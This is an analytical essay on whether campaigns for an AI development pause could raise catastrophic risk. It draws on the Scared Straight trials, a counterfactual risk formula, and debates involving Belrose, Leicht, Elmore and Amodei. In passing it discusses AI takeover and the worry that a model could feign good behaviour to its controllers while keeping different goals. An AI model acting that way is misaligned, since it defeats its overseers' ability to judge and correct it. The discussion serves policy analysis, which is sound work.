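# Whether a strategy for reducing AI risk could increase it, and how to test a policy ask

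## What it means for a safety policy to be wrong in sign

Some people campaign for governments to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI by halting the development of more capable systems, restricting exports of the chips that train them, or putting the work under tighter central control. Others who also fear a catastrophe argue that some of these campaigns, or the resulting laws, would make one more likely. They think such a strategy is wrong in sign, meaning that it moves the outcome in the opposite direction from the one its supporters intend, compared with not pursuing it. A few critics also question the aim, because they think people who used AI to seize power might do worse things with that power than an AI would.

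Nobody has run an experiment on a policy of this kind for AI. Criminologists have run several on a policy of their own.

### The Scared Straight trials

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme to frighten delinquent teenagers out of crime. The teenagers visited the prison, where inmates described life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants had stayed law-abiding for three months afterwards. It claimed a 94 per cent success rate but offered no comparison group. More than 30 American states soon copied the programme, which was cheap and fitted common ideas about getting tough on crime.

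Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in the Cochrane systematic review *'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials that assigned young people to a prison visit or to no visit, eight at random and one by alternation. The trials covered 946 participants in eight states between 1967 and 1992. Seven reported the share of each group that later offended, according to official records. Pooled, these seven gave an odds ratio of 1.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36), meaning that the visits raised the odds of offending by about two thirds. If 50 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, that ratio implies that about 63 would have offended with one.

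The New Jersey trial found the largest gap, with 41 per cent of the visitors and 11 per cent of the others committing new offences, but three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers to it had botched the random assignment. Without that trial, the pooled ratio falls to 1.47, still above 1. In California, police arrested 81 per cent of the participants and 67 per cent of the control group, even though the participants scored better on all eight measures of attitude. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered a survey all supported the prison tours, but 17 per cent of the visitors and 12 per cent of the controls had new contact with the police, a gap that was not statistically significant. Without the control groups, the attitude scores and the survey would have made the programmes look successful.

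The finding of harm comes from trials that were small, old and all American. *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) reached a milder verdict. It pooled 13 studies, some without random assignment, and counted self-reported offences and later follow-ups as well as early official records. It found an effect on delinquency of −0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations in attitudes towards delinquency. Results looked better at longer follow-ups, though the average effect on delinquency after six months still did not differ reliably from zero. The case for harm therefore rests on officially recorded offending soon after the visit, and it deserves less confidence than Petrosino and colleagues place in it, although neither review found that the visits reliably reduce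 crime.

Nobody knows why the visits would cause crime, either. One guess is that delinquent teenagers influence each other when a programme brings them together. Another is that brutal presentations provoke defiance, but one of the largest harmful effects came from a Michigan trial in which the teenagers toured a reformatory and heard no presentation. A trial can reveal the sign of an effect without revealing its mechanism. In the debate over AI policy, people have proposed many mechanisms but run no trials.

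### Useless, costly and wrong in sign

A safety policy is wrong in sign if it worsens what it was supposed to improve. This is different from a useless policy, which doesn't change the outcome, and from one that improves the outcome but has serious drawbacks, such as high spending, lost liberty or delayed medical research. The difference matters most when supporters decide how hard to push. Extra effort is wasted on a useless policy, and it produces more of the intended effect if the policy works but has drawbacks. If the policy is wrong in sign, putting more money and competent people behind it increases the damage.

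Grabosky's *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* similarly distinguishes programmes that simply fail from those that backfire or cause harm that offsets much of their benefit. When the outcome is the risk of a catastrophe, an offsetting harm can make a policy wrong in sign only if it adds to that risk. Suppose a law makes one kind of disaster less likely and another kind more likely. If the second effect is larger, the law is wrong in sign with respect to total risk, however well it works against the first kind. If the offsetting harm is slower economic growth, the law is costly but still has the right sign.

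Sign errors seem to be a minority of policy failures, at least where researchers have counted. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies of crime prevention programmes. Of the 645 effects measured, 232 were desirable, 391 (about 61 per cent) were null and 22 (about 3 per cent) were harmful. That is enough harm to take sign errors seriously, but not enough to presume that a policy has one. The tally probably misses some harm, because a single small trial often cannot detect it. Five of the seven Scared Straight trials count as null here, although results in every one of them favoured the control group. The figure also transfers poorly to AI, because crime prevention programmes affect a few hundred people at a time and leave the rest of the world as it was, whereas a halt to AI development would change what rival companies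 and governments do.

### The terms of the AI debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, using very large amounts of computing power. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback rather than programming goals in directly, so a system that behaves well in training may still have learned to pursue a different goal.

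That possibility is the usual starting point for fears of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world against human wishes. In a human takeover, one person or a small group seizes control with the help of AI, which may be perfectly aligned in the sense that it does what they want. Solving alignment would thus remove the danger of AI takeover but not that of human takeover, which it could even increase, since a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys.

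A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI. One company could pause on its own, one country could impose a pause on its companies, or several countries could agree on one. People who argue about "a pause" without saying which they mean often misunderstand each other, because a halt that binds every developer has very different effects from one that binds a single developer.

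### From a campaign to its result

A campaign's effect on the world depends on how it changes opinion and politics, which version of the policy is enacted as a result, how that version changes the probability of catastrophe, and how the possible outcomes differ in value.

A campaign can backfire even if no law passes. At the start of the chain, campaigners publish, lobby and march, and some voters, officials and company staff change their minds, possibly in the unwanted direction. Grabosky notes that the threat of a ban on certain firearms may lead people to buy more of them while they still can, and that proposals to regulate weapons can provoke strong resistance. Similarly, a campaign for a pause could prompt AI developers to hurry before a deadline, or could make AI safety the cause of one political party and so lose the support of the other.

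The policy that politicians adopt may differ from the policy ask, the specific measure the campaign requested. Legislators trade clauses away, agencies write the details, and companies lobby for exemptions. A campaign might ask for a verified international halt and get a national one that exempts military projects. A rule can also become less effective after adoption. Grabosky notes that regulators may be reluctant to enforce standards they consider too strict, so a severe law can lead to lax supervision.

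The next link is the enacted version's effect on the probability of catastrophe, which is the subject of most of the technical argument about a pause. Criminologists have long known that prevention may push an activity somewhere else, where it can become more serious or harder to address. A pause in one country might likewise shift frontier development to less careful developers abroad, which is one of several ways critics think it could backfire. A pause might also give alignment researchers more time.

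The sign of a policy depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Merging all frontier development into a single government project might lower the chance of AI takeover, since the project would have no rivals to race against. It might also raise the chance of human takeover, since whoever ran the project would control the only frontier systems. Someone who considers human takeover much worse than AI takeover could accept every factual claim the policy's supporters make and still conclude that it has the wrong sign.

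An error at any one of these links can reverse the result. If the enacted version raises the risk, a more successful campaign does more damage. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a campaign for a harmful policy provokes a backlash against it and so lowers the risk. Evidence about one link therefore cannot establish the sign on its own. A poll in which a message wins support is evidence about opinion, as the Californian attitude scores were, and the arrest results there went in the opposite direction.

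### A formula for a campaign's effect

The links fit into a single sum. Start with a list of all the enacted outcomes that might follow, including the one in which nobody enacts anything, and draw up the list so that exactly one entry will come true. The campaign's effect on risk is then

change in risk = Σᵢ [ P(i with the campaign) − P(i without the campaign) ] × R(i)

The symbol Σᵢ means to calculate the expression for each outcome i on the list and add up the results. P(i with the campaign) is the probability of outcome i if the campaign goes ahead. P(i without the campaign) is its probability in the counterfactual, where the campaign never started. The difference in the brackets is how much the campaign changes the probability of that outcome through its combined effects on opinion, politics and enactment. R(i) is the risk of catastrophe if outcome i comes about. The campaign lowers the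 risk if the total is negative and is wrong in sign if the total is positive.

Written this way, the formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Replacing R(i) with expected harm accounts for differences in how bad they are. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of catastrophe under outcome i multiplied by how bad it would be, summed over all kinds. The rest of the formula stays the same, but the sign of the total may change.

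The probabilities on the list add up to one with the campaign and also add up to one without it, so the differences in the brackets must add up to zero. Whatever probability a campaign gives to one outcome it takes from others. It follows that one can subtract the risk under no enactment, R(0), from every R(i) and get the same total:

change in risk = Σᵢ [ P(i with the campaign) − P(i without the campaign) ] × [ R(i) − R(0) ]

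In this form, each enacted outcome is weighted by how much safer or more dangerous it is than no new policy. A campaign for a decent law can therefore do harm. If the campaign mostly takes probability away from a better law that was about to pass, the total is positive, even though the law it wins is safer than no law.

The formula assumes that a campaign affects risk only through what gets enacted, but a campaign may also affect where talented researchers choose to work or whether company staff trust safety advocates. The list of outcomes can include these effects if it is divided more finely, with separate entries and risks for "a national pause, with the companies cooperating" and "a national pause, with the companies hostile". The list then grows quickly, and each entry needs probabilities and a risk that no one can estimate directly from past cases.

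### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about a pause often shift between three questions that are distinct in the formula: whether the ideal policy is good, whether the version likely to be enacted is good, and whether campaigning for the policy is good. Judging the ideal policy means comparing R for the measure exactly as its designers describe it with R(0). Judging the enacted version means making the same comparison for the measure a real legislature would probably adopt. Judging the campaign requires the whole sum.

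Welsh and Rocque, writing about crime prevention, distinguish theory failure, where the basic idea is unsound, from implementation failure, where a sound idea is badly carried out. They class Scared Straight as a theory failure because the evaluators reported no trouble in running the prison visits as planned. They blame implementation for the harmful results of five drug courts because drug courts cut reoffending by 12 per cent on average. They infer this by elimination, and concede that the original studies include too little detail about how the courts operated to confirm it. The distinction still applies to AI policy. A critic who thinks that even a perfectly verified worldwide pause would raise the risk alleges a theory failure. If the critic would welcome such a pause but expects a leaky national one instead, the objection is closer to an implementation failure, and better drafting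 or a different ask might answer it.

Campaigning for a policy can have a different effect from the policy itself, whether as proposed or as enacted. A campaign for a policy that would be good even in its likely enacted form may do harm if it fails and leaves legislators hostile to anything similar. A campaign for a bad, unworkable policy may lower the risk by making a modest law, such as a duty to report safety tests, look like a reasonable compromise.

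*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, offers a standard that can be applied to campaigning. Stein-Perlman considers a plan good to the extent that it is expected to improve important decisions "in the counterfactual where you try to implement it". Because the standard is about trying, failed attempts and distorted successes count along with the hoped-for result. Stein-Perlman also suggests first listing the actors one might influence, then establishing which actions are open to each and which of those would be desirable, then examining the incentives each actor faces, and only then looking for a way to move them. An advocate who stops at what it would be good for a government to do has assessed the ideal policy but not the government's incentives, which will shape the version it enacts.

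## The case that campaigning for a pause lowers the risk

Campaigners for a pause believe that nobody knows how to ensure the safety of AI systems much more capable than today's, and that companies may build such systems before anybody finds out. They mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities and acts without human control. The June 2026 Persuasion essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that an international ban is the only solution because capabilities are growing much faster than research into understanding and controlling AI.

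Some people who build these systems agree that the methods are missing. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Because his employer would benefit from having a plan, his admission is good evidence about the state of the research, but it is weaker evidence that researchers could not find a plan in time.

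Time is therefore the scarce input. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, so capabilities may pull further ahead of safety research. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and an opponent of a pause, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

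Campaigners doubt that milder measures would provide that time. In 2026 the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. A review may reveal that a model is dangerous without showing developers how to fix the problem or requiring them to stop.

Stricter schemes do give someone the power to stop a company. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model that the model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. If they are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that this may halt development too late and ignores dangers that arise without deployment, such as the theft of a company's algorithms. He also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling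 case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to approve.

If nobody can make the case, strict auditors would refuse every dangerous model and the scheme would become a pause. Westover's objection is therefore largely a prediction that auditors will give in to pressure. Whoever decides when a pause may end would face the same pressure, so campaigners for a pause need an answer to it too.

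### Halts, bans and pacing

The broadest demand is for a global, indefinite moratorium on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed. Holly Elmore, an American campaigner, argued for one in 2023. Other campaigners want to ban only superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes a worldwide ban that would let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people have signed a similar call that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in 2025.

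Legislators took up the idea in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

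A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice less than a halt to all frontier work, but it is harder to enforce. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Developers might not know that a system met this definition until they had built it, so regulators would have to predict which projects could produce one. They would have to predict less to enforce a halt at the current frontier.

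Employees of the AI companies have asked for much less. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories asked for preparation for later coordination and did not call for a change of pace now. They want those tools because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would do better if all held back.

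In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. He proposed three steps: each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing progress does not mean halting model training.

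On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, which companies could cross only with matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no values for these thresholds.

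Amodei still rejects a pause, so his proposals should not be counted as support for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that the first reason seems to concern a pause that China does not join, and that Amodei has not said whether he would want one that bound everybody. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his demand for a ban.

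### The case against waiting

Many people who think a pause will eventually be needed would rather not have it yet. A later pause would give researchers more advanced models to study and to use as assistants. Political goodwill might last for only a few months of delay, which would be better kept for later. If governments stopped development and no danger appeared, the public might also turn against AI safety measures in general.

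Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about aligning dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This removes one objection to pausing now, although researchers might learn still more from next year's models.

Supporters of an early pause reply that nobody can stop the industry whenever they choose. Campaigners first have to win over the public and politicians. Officials then have to work out how to track chips and verify compliance, and governments have to negotiate, probably more than once. Companies keep developing AI throughout. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is, so nobody can plan to stop just short of it. A pause that close to the threshold would also be fragile, because a single violation could produce a dangerous system.

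They also deny that an early pause would use up political capital. In their view, many people dislike AI but think its progress can't be stopped, and this belief is a major obstacle to a pause. A first pause would prove that belief wrong and leave laws and monitoring systems in place for a second.

The claim that pausing frontier AI would build political capacity for later pauses is plausible but untested, since nobody has tried a pause on this scale. Critics point to the Covid lockdowns, which gave governments practice but may have made the public less willing to accept such measures again. That comparison may exaggerate the backlash, because a halt to frontier AI would disturb daily life far less. But a first pause would make a second one easier only if people believed the first had worked, and a successful pause would leave no catastrophe to point to.

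According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to disable both. A government can evidently restrict an American company's products without the delay of negotiating a treaty first. However, the measure restricted only the use of existing models, not the development of new ones. An agreement with China would take much longer, so the argument from delay is stronger for an international pause than for an emergency stop in one country.

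### Elmore's case for public campaigning

Elmore argues that people who worry about AI have relied too heavily on working inside companies and government. Public support would help politicians resist the industry's lobbyists. It would also help the insiders, because a company under public pressure has more reason to let safety evaluators in. Campaigners for a pause want regulation to slow the industry down, which is what critics of regulation usually complain about. As an example of such delay, Elmore cites the American law that requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects in advance. These assessments take 3.4 years on average.

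She thinks campaigners should communicate the purpose of a law and leave its details to others, since legislatures rewrite whatever they receive. "Pause AI" suits this approach because it is hard to misread in a harmful way, whereas "regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. The slogan also shifts the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that AI systems are dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that their systems are safe. Even a campaign that failed to win a pause could make licensing or monitoring look moderate.

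Some researchers fear that society will get only one chance at a pause and should save it for when AI is speeding up its own development. Elmore replies that there is no reliable way to time an ask. An unfamiliar policy gains support as people hear more about it, so anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now. This is a good reason to campaign early, but it does not show when the pause should begin. Campaigners could ask today for a law that halts development once AI reaches a specified capability. The case for an immediate halt also depends on the argument that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies.

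Elmore's historical evidence is thin. She says advocacy helped end American slavery, win women the vote and bring in Prohibition. All three campaigns got what they asked for, so they can't be used to estimate how often campaigns fail or backfire. Prohibition lasted only from 1920 to 1933, and Elmore leaves open whether every such change was desirable. She also concedes that a campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue, and that better algorithms developed during a pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. Critics of a pause give both dangers far more weight.

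### Safety research without governance

Some advocates turn the accusation of backfiring around. *P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* presents an argument that safety research is itself wrong in sign while governance is weak. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
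2. Cautious companies, which follow higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies do.

Suppose researchers show that models need an extra round of tests. Cautious companies run the tests and lose time whenever a model fails and needs retraining. Reckless companies skip them and pull ahead. Their better models then attract investment and help build the next generation, so their lead grows. If the researchers had achieved less, the cautious companies would have lost less time, and a lucky breakthrough might have put them in front. The best outcome combines strong research with strong policy, because regulators then impose the tests on every company.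 The post therefore recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets.

Even if all four premises are true, the research does harm only if the added risk from reckless companies being more likely to lead outweighs the benefit of safer models at the cautious ones. In an example with invented numbers, there are two companies, and only the leader can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 10 per cent if the cautious company leads and 30 per cent if the reckless one does. If each is equally likely to lead, the total risk is 20 per cent. New research then halves the cautious company's risk to 5 per cent but slows it down, so its chance of leading falls to 40 per cent. The total risk is still 20 per cent (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30). If the cautious company's chance of leading fell below 40 per cent, the research would raise the total risk.

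The result changes if the reckless company adopts even a little of the research. If doing so cuts its risk from 30 to 25 per cent, the research would do harm only if the cautious company's chance of leading fell below 25 per cent.

The author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest. In its favour, safety tests use computing power, and a cautious company may turn down profitable contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department ended with the government designating the company a supply chain risk, which bars federal contractors from using its products. Yet by September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The argument predicts that a company with Anthropic's reputation for caution should fall behind.

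One company's example cannot refute the premise, because Anthropic may lead in spite of its caution. Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic may also be less cautious than its reputation suggests. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote in a social media post, which Common Dreams reproduced, that the only federal bill the company had supported contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. Caution probably puts a company at some disadvantage, but the argument holds only if that disadvantage is large enough to decide who leads, and there is little evidence that it is.

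The fourth premise also looks doubtful. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This is his own account, and he has every reason to defend the strategy. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but thezvi says neither company has given them the full access an employee would have. Safety practices evidently spread somewhat without a law, and in the invented example a little spreading was enough to reverse the result. The argument therefore supports adding policy work to safety research much better than it supports the claim that the research does harm.

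### What the view must assume

The case for campaigning depends on an assumption about each step from a campaign to its result. The first is that campaigning moves opinion and politics in the intended direction. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites American polls in which 67 per cent of people think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. So a campaign starts with a sympathetic public, but the polls do not show whether campaigners created that sympathy or could turn it into votes.

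The second assumption is that the enacted version will bind enough developers. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both governments turned down a request milder than a pause, although they have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto, and 80,000 Hours warns that a bill able to win those votes might be too weak to be useful. If campaigners win a pause in only one country, they can no longer rely on arguments for an international pause.

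The enacted pause must then make a catastrophe less likely. If the goal is to give alignment research more time, researchers must make real progress during the pause, and development must not resume before they do. Miotti believes that only slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. On that view, a temporary pause helps only if it leads to a lasting ban.

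Finally, the harms that a pause makes more likely must not cancel its benefit. To enforce a worldwide halt, governments would need the power to inspect data centres and punish violators, and a government exempt from the rules could use its own AI to seize more power. Campaigners who focus on extinction must assume this danger is smaller than the one they would remove.

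## The case that campaigning for a pause raises the risk

Many opponents of a pause also think that AI could end in catastrophe. In March 2023 about 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The companies carried on, but the letter drew attention to slowing AI as a way to protect humanity, according to *Debate series*, which announced an online debate on the subject for that September. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that all the participants considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Many of them had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find one who would defend a six-month halt.

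### Belrose's argument

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She reasoned that engineers rarely make a complicated system safe at the first attempt, so they repeatedly observe how it behaves and correct it, and that alignment researchers work on AI models in the same way. A pause would limit them to existing models, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4 or weaker. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers would learn little more until they had a stronger model to study.

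As evidence, Belrose points to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no AI that remotely resembled a general intelligence and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She thinks some of the theories did harm by misleading later researchers, though Daniel Filan objected in the debate that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book of the period, got some things right. The comparison is loose, because researchers in a pause would keep the latest models, which are now far more capable than GPT-4.

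Belrose also worries that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Without a pause, she expects gradual progress, because each further increase in computing power improves a model by less than the one before. Developers can then use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. Most proposals for a pause would stop companies from training new models but let chip makers keep improving their hardware, which Belrose expected to be at least 16 times faster after ten years. The computing power that companies could not use during the pause is called a compute overhang. When the pause ended, they could use all of it at once and build models much more powerful than any researchers had studied. Governments could lift the pause in stages to soften the jump, but Belrose doubts they would manage it while rivals abroad were catching up.

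Her argument for gradual progress rests on diminishing returns to computing power. It does not account for AI systems that do AI research themselves, which could cause a sudden jump even if nobody paused.

Finally, a pause that covered only some countries would move AI work to less careful places. Companies in the paused countries could run illegal projects on computers rented abroad. The least cautious researchers could take jobs with foreign developers, often without leaving home, and governments outside the pause would try to attract the investment. *Pause For Thought* adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so they would fall behind the rest.

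Belrose finds these dangers decisive partly because she is optimistic about alignment. Developers can read and adjust every number inside an AI model, which nobody can do with the brain of a child or a pet. She argues that training, which changes those numbers to improve the model's performance, would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does not earn better feedback. Other participants answered that a model might say nice things to the people who control it while keeping different goals, so its good behaviour would prove little. David Manheim, who supported a pause, concluded that the two sides mostly shared values but differed in their predictions, and that those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause.

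### The pause that supporters ask for

Supporters complained that Belrose was attacking a pause nobody wanted. One of them commented on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that he had asked governments to stop the more dangerous models immediately, as a prelude to a global moratorium, and had never proposed "a pause for a while in a few places". Manheim also thought that many opponents had objected to something supporters weren't suggesting. The complaint was still current three years later. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with a supporter calling for a mutually enforceable agreement with China and an opponent objecting that America can't pause unilaterally.

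Supporters are describing the policy they want, while Belrose is forecasting the one that would be enacted, so they could both be right. To refute her, supporters would need to show that campaigning for a worldwide pause mainly makes a worldwide pause more likely. Manheim cited successful international bans, such as those on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, but Belrose thinks countries would give up far more wealth and military power by forgoing advanced AI than they did by accepting those bans. By the end of the debate, Manheim accepted that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

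A worldwide pause would leave developers no unregulated country to move to, and if it also stopped progress in chips, it would prevent most of the overhang. But it would still deprive alignment researchers of stronger models. Belrose opposes even a global pause that achieved its supporters' goals, because she thinks a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. *Pause For Thought* calls such fears silly, because international treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or don't comply. That makes tyranny seem less likely, but it also makes Belrose's other prediction, that a pause would have gaps, more credible.

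### A coalition with other priorities

In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, explains how American politics could produce the bad version. He addresses readers who care only about preventing a catastrophe. He wrote a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of data centres, the large computing facilities that frontier AI depends on.

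He expects moderates in Congress to reject a pause. It could pass only if people from both ends of politics joined against AI because they feared for their jobs, disliked technology companies, or worried about inequality or the environment. Nearly all of these causes have more voters and stronger lobbies than preventing catastrophe does, so when the coalition had to trade clauses away, it would start with the ones that safety advocates needed. The law might stop companies from building data centres but not restrict how they used their most capable models internally.

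The electoral calendar would make this worse. Congress could pass a domestic halt before the next presidential primaries, but an international treaty would take much longer to negotiate. Politicians with the votes for a domestic halt would pass it, campaign on it and promise to deal with other countries later.

In most areas of policy, winning half of what a campaign asked for is still progress. Leicht thinks a pause is different because it would work only with a treaty. If America stopped alone, he argues, computing power, money and researchers would eventually move to other countries, where American voters would have no influence and developers would have learned to avoid a backlash. Even one country that refused to sign could become the new centre of development. He doubts that the United States has enough goodwill among its allies, or enough leverage over China, to create an international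 institution quickly.

Under the formula for a campaign's effect, Leicht's argument holds only if a domestic halt is worse than no pause and campaigning mostly produces domestic halts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with no pause, 24 per cent with a domestic halt and 10 per cent with a worldwide one. A campaign raises the probability of a domestic halt by 6 percentage points and that of a worldwide halt by 2. The first change adds 0.24 points to the total risk (0.06 × 4) and the second removes 0.20 (0.02 × 10), so the campaign raises the risk by 0.04 points. It would lower the risk if it added less than 2.5 points to the probability of a domestic halt for every point it added to that of a worldwide one. If domestic halts often led to treaties, the figure of 24 per cent would be too high.

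### Buying time or reshuffling the deck

Leicht also thinks the world has been lucky with AI so far. Developers already use nearly all the computing power they can get, so there is little overhang. Several private companies share the lead, and competition for staff and customers restrains each of them. Liberal democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives voters some power over the technology. He would rather not risk a pause, which could destroy all three advantages.

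*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), a reply published on the forum LessWrong, calls it silly to compare a pause to drawing a new situation at random, because a pause is supposed to buy time to improve the situation. It also disputes that the present situation is lucky, arguing that competition drives companies to race and that control of the supply chain matters little if the race ends in extinction whoever wins. It adds that AI that can do research without humans would speed up progress by much more than the overhang would.

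Leicht answered that he had not explained the point well enough. He doubts that today's AI companies and their investors would survive a pause, since their business depends on continual expansion. People would still know that advanced AI was feasible and would still want the profits and strategic power, so they would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that campaigners would not notice. The next attempt might depend less on an international supply chain, and a government might lead it.

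This is a believable account of how a long halt could drive development out of sight, but a short one would do less damage to the companies. The argument also depends on how safe the present course is. The critic asked Leicht how likely he thought a catastrophe was if companies built superintelligence with roughly today's methods, and suspected that Leicht expected them to solve the technical problem. Someone who thinks the current course will probably end well has a lot to lose from disruption, while someone who thinks it will almost certainly kill everyone would accept a worse-run industry in exchange for a few more years.

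### Who would stop a unilateral halt

The critic doubts that America would ever pause alone, because national security officials would strongly oppose it and the president would either veto the bill or try to negotiate an international pause instead. If so, the campaign would produce either a treaty or nothing, and Leicht's worst case would almost never happen.

Leicht thinks this asks too much of the officials. They would have to be too weak, or too uninterested, to kill the pause, yet strong enough to delay a popular measure for months or years while diplomats negotiated. Leicht also doubts that a president would veto the bill, since the president would probably respond to the same public pressure as the 60 senators needed to pass it. By the time campaigners realised that nobody would make the pause international, it would be too late to stop it.

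President Trump rejected Amodei's much milder call for a slowdown. This supports the critic's view that the current administration would not pause unilaterally, but not the idea that the president would seek an international pause instead.

Leicht and his critic each accuse the other of assuming an unlikely balance of power. The critic says Leicht imagines safety advocates with just enough influence to popularise a pause but too little to affect its contents. Leicht replies that this combination is quite likely. Campaigners can play a small but significant part in making a movement popular, but persuading it to insist on something as demanding as a treaty is much harder. He seems right, because a coalition welcomes extra supporters but has reason to resist a demand that could delay its victory for years.

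However, Leicht agrees with the critic that a movement against AI will arise whatever safety advocates do, which weakens Leicht's case against safety advocates. If the movement would have demanded a pause anyway, as the critic expects, they are responsible only for how they change its strength and demands. Leicht's remaining objection is that joining would damage their cause's reputation without gaining them enough influence to justify it.

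The data-centre bill provides some evidence about that influence. Leicht predicted that a coalition might drop the export ban, but the bill includes one, according to Sanders's summary, which is quoted in a comment on the reply. It would bar exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws, including laws to protect humanity from "existential risks". Leicht knew about the export controls and considered them inadequate, because supply chains can move and foreign developers already own many chips. The bill that Sanders introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence, so fear of catastrophe has evidently shaped what the movement's leaders ask for. Neither text shows which clauses would survive the negotiations Leicht describes.

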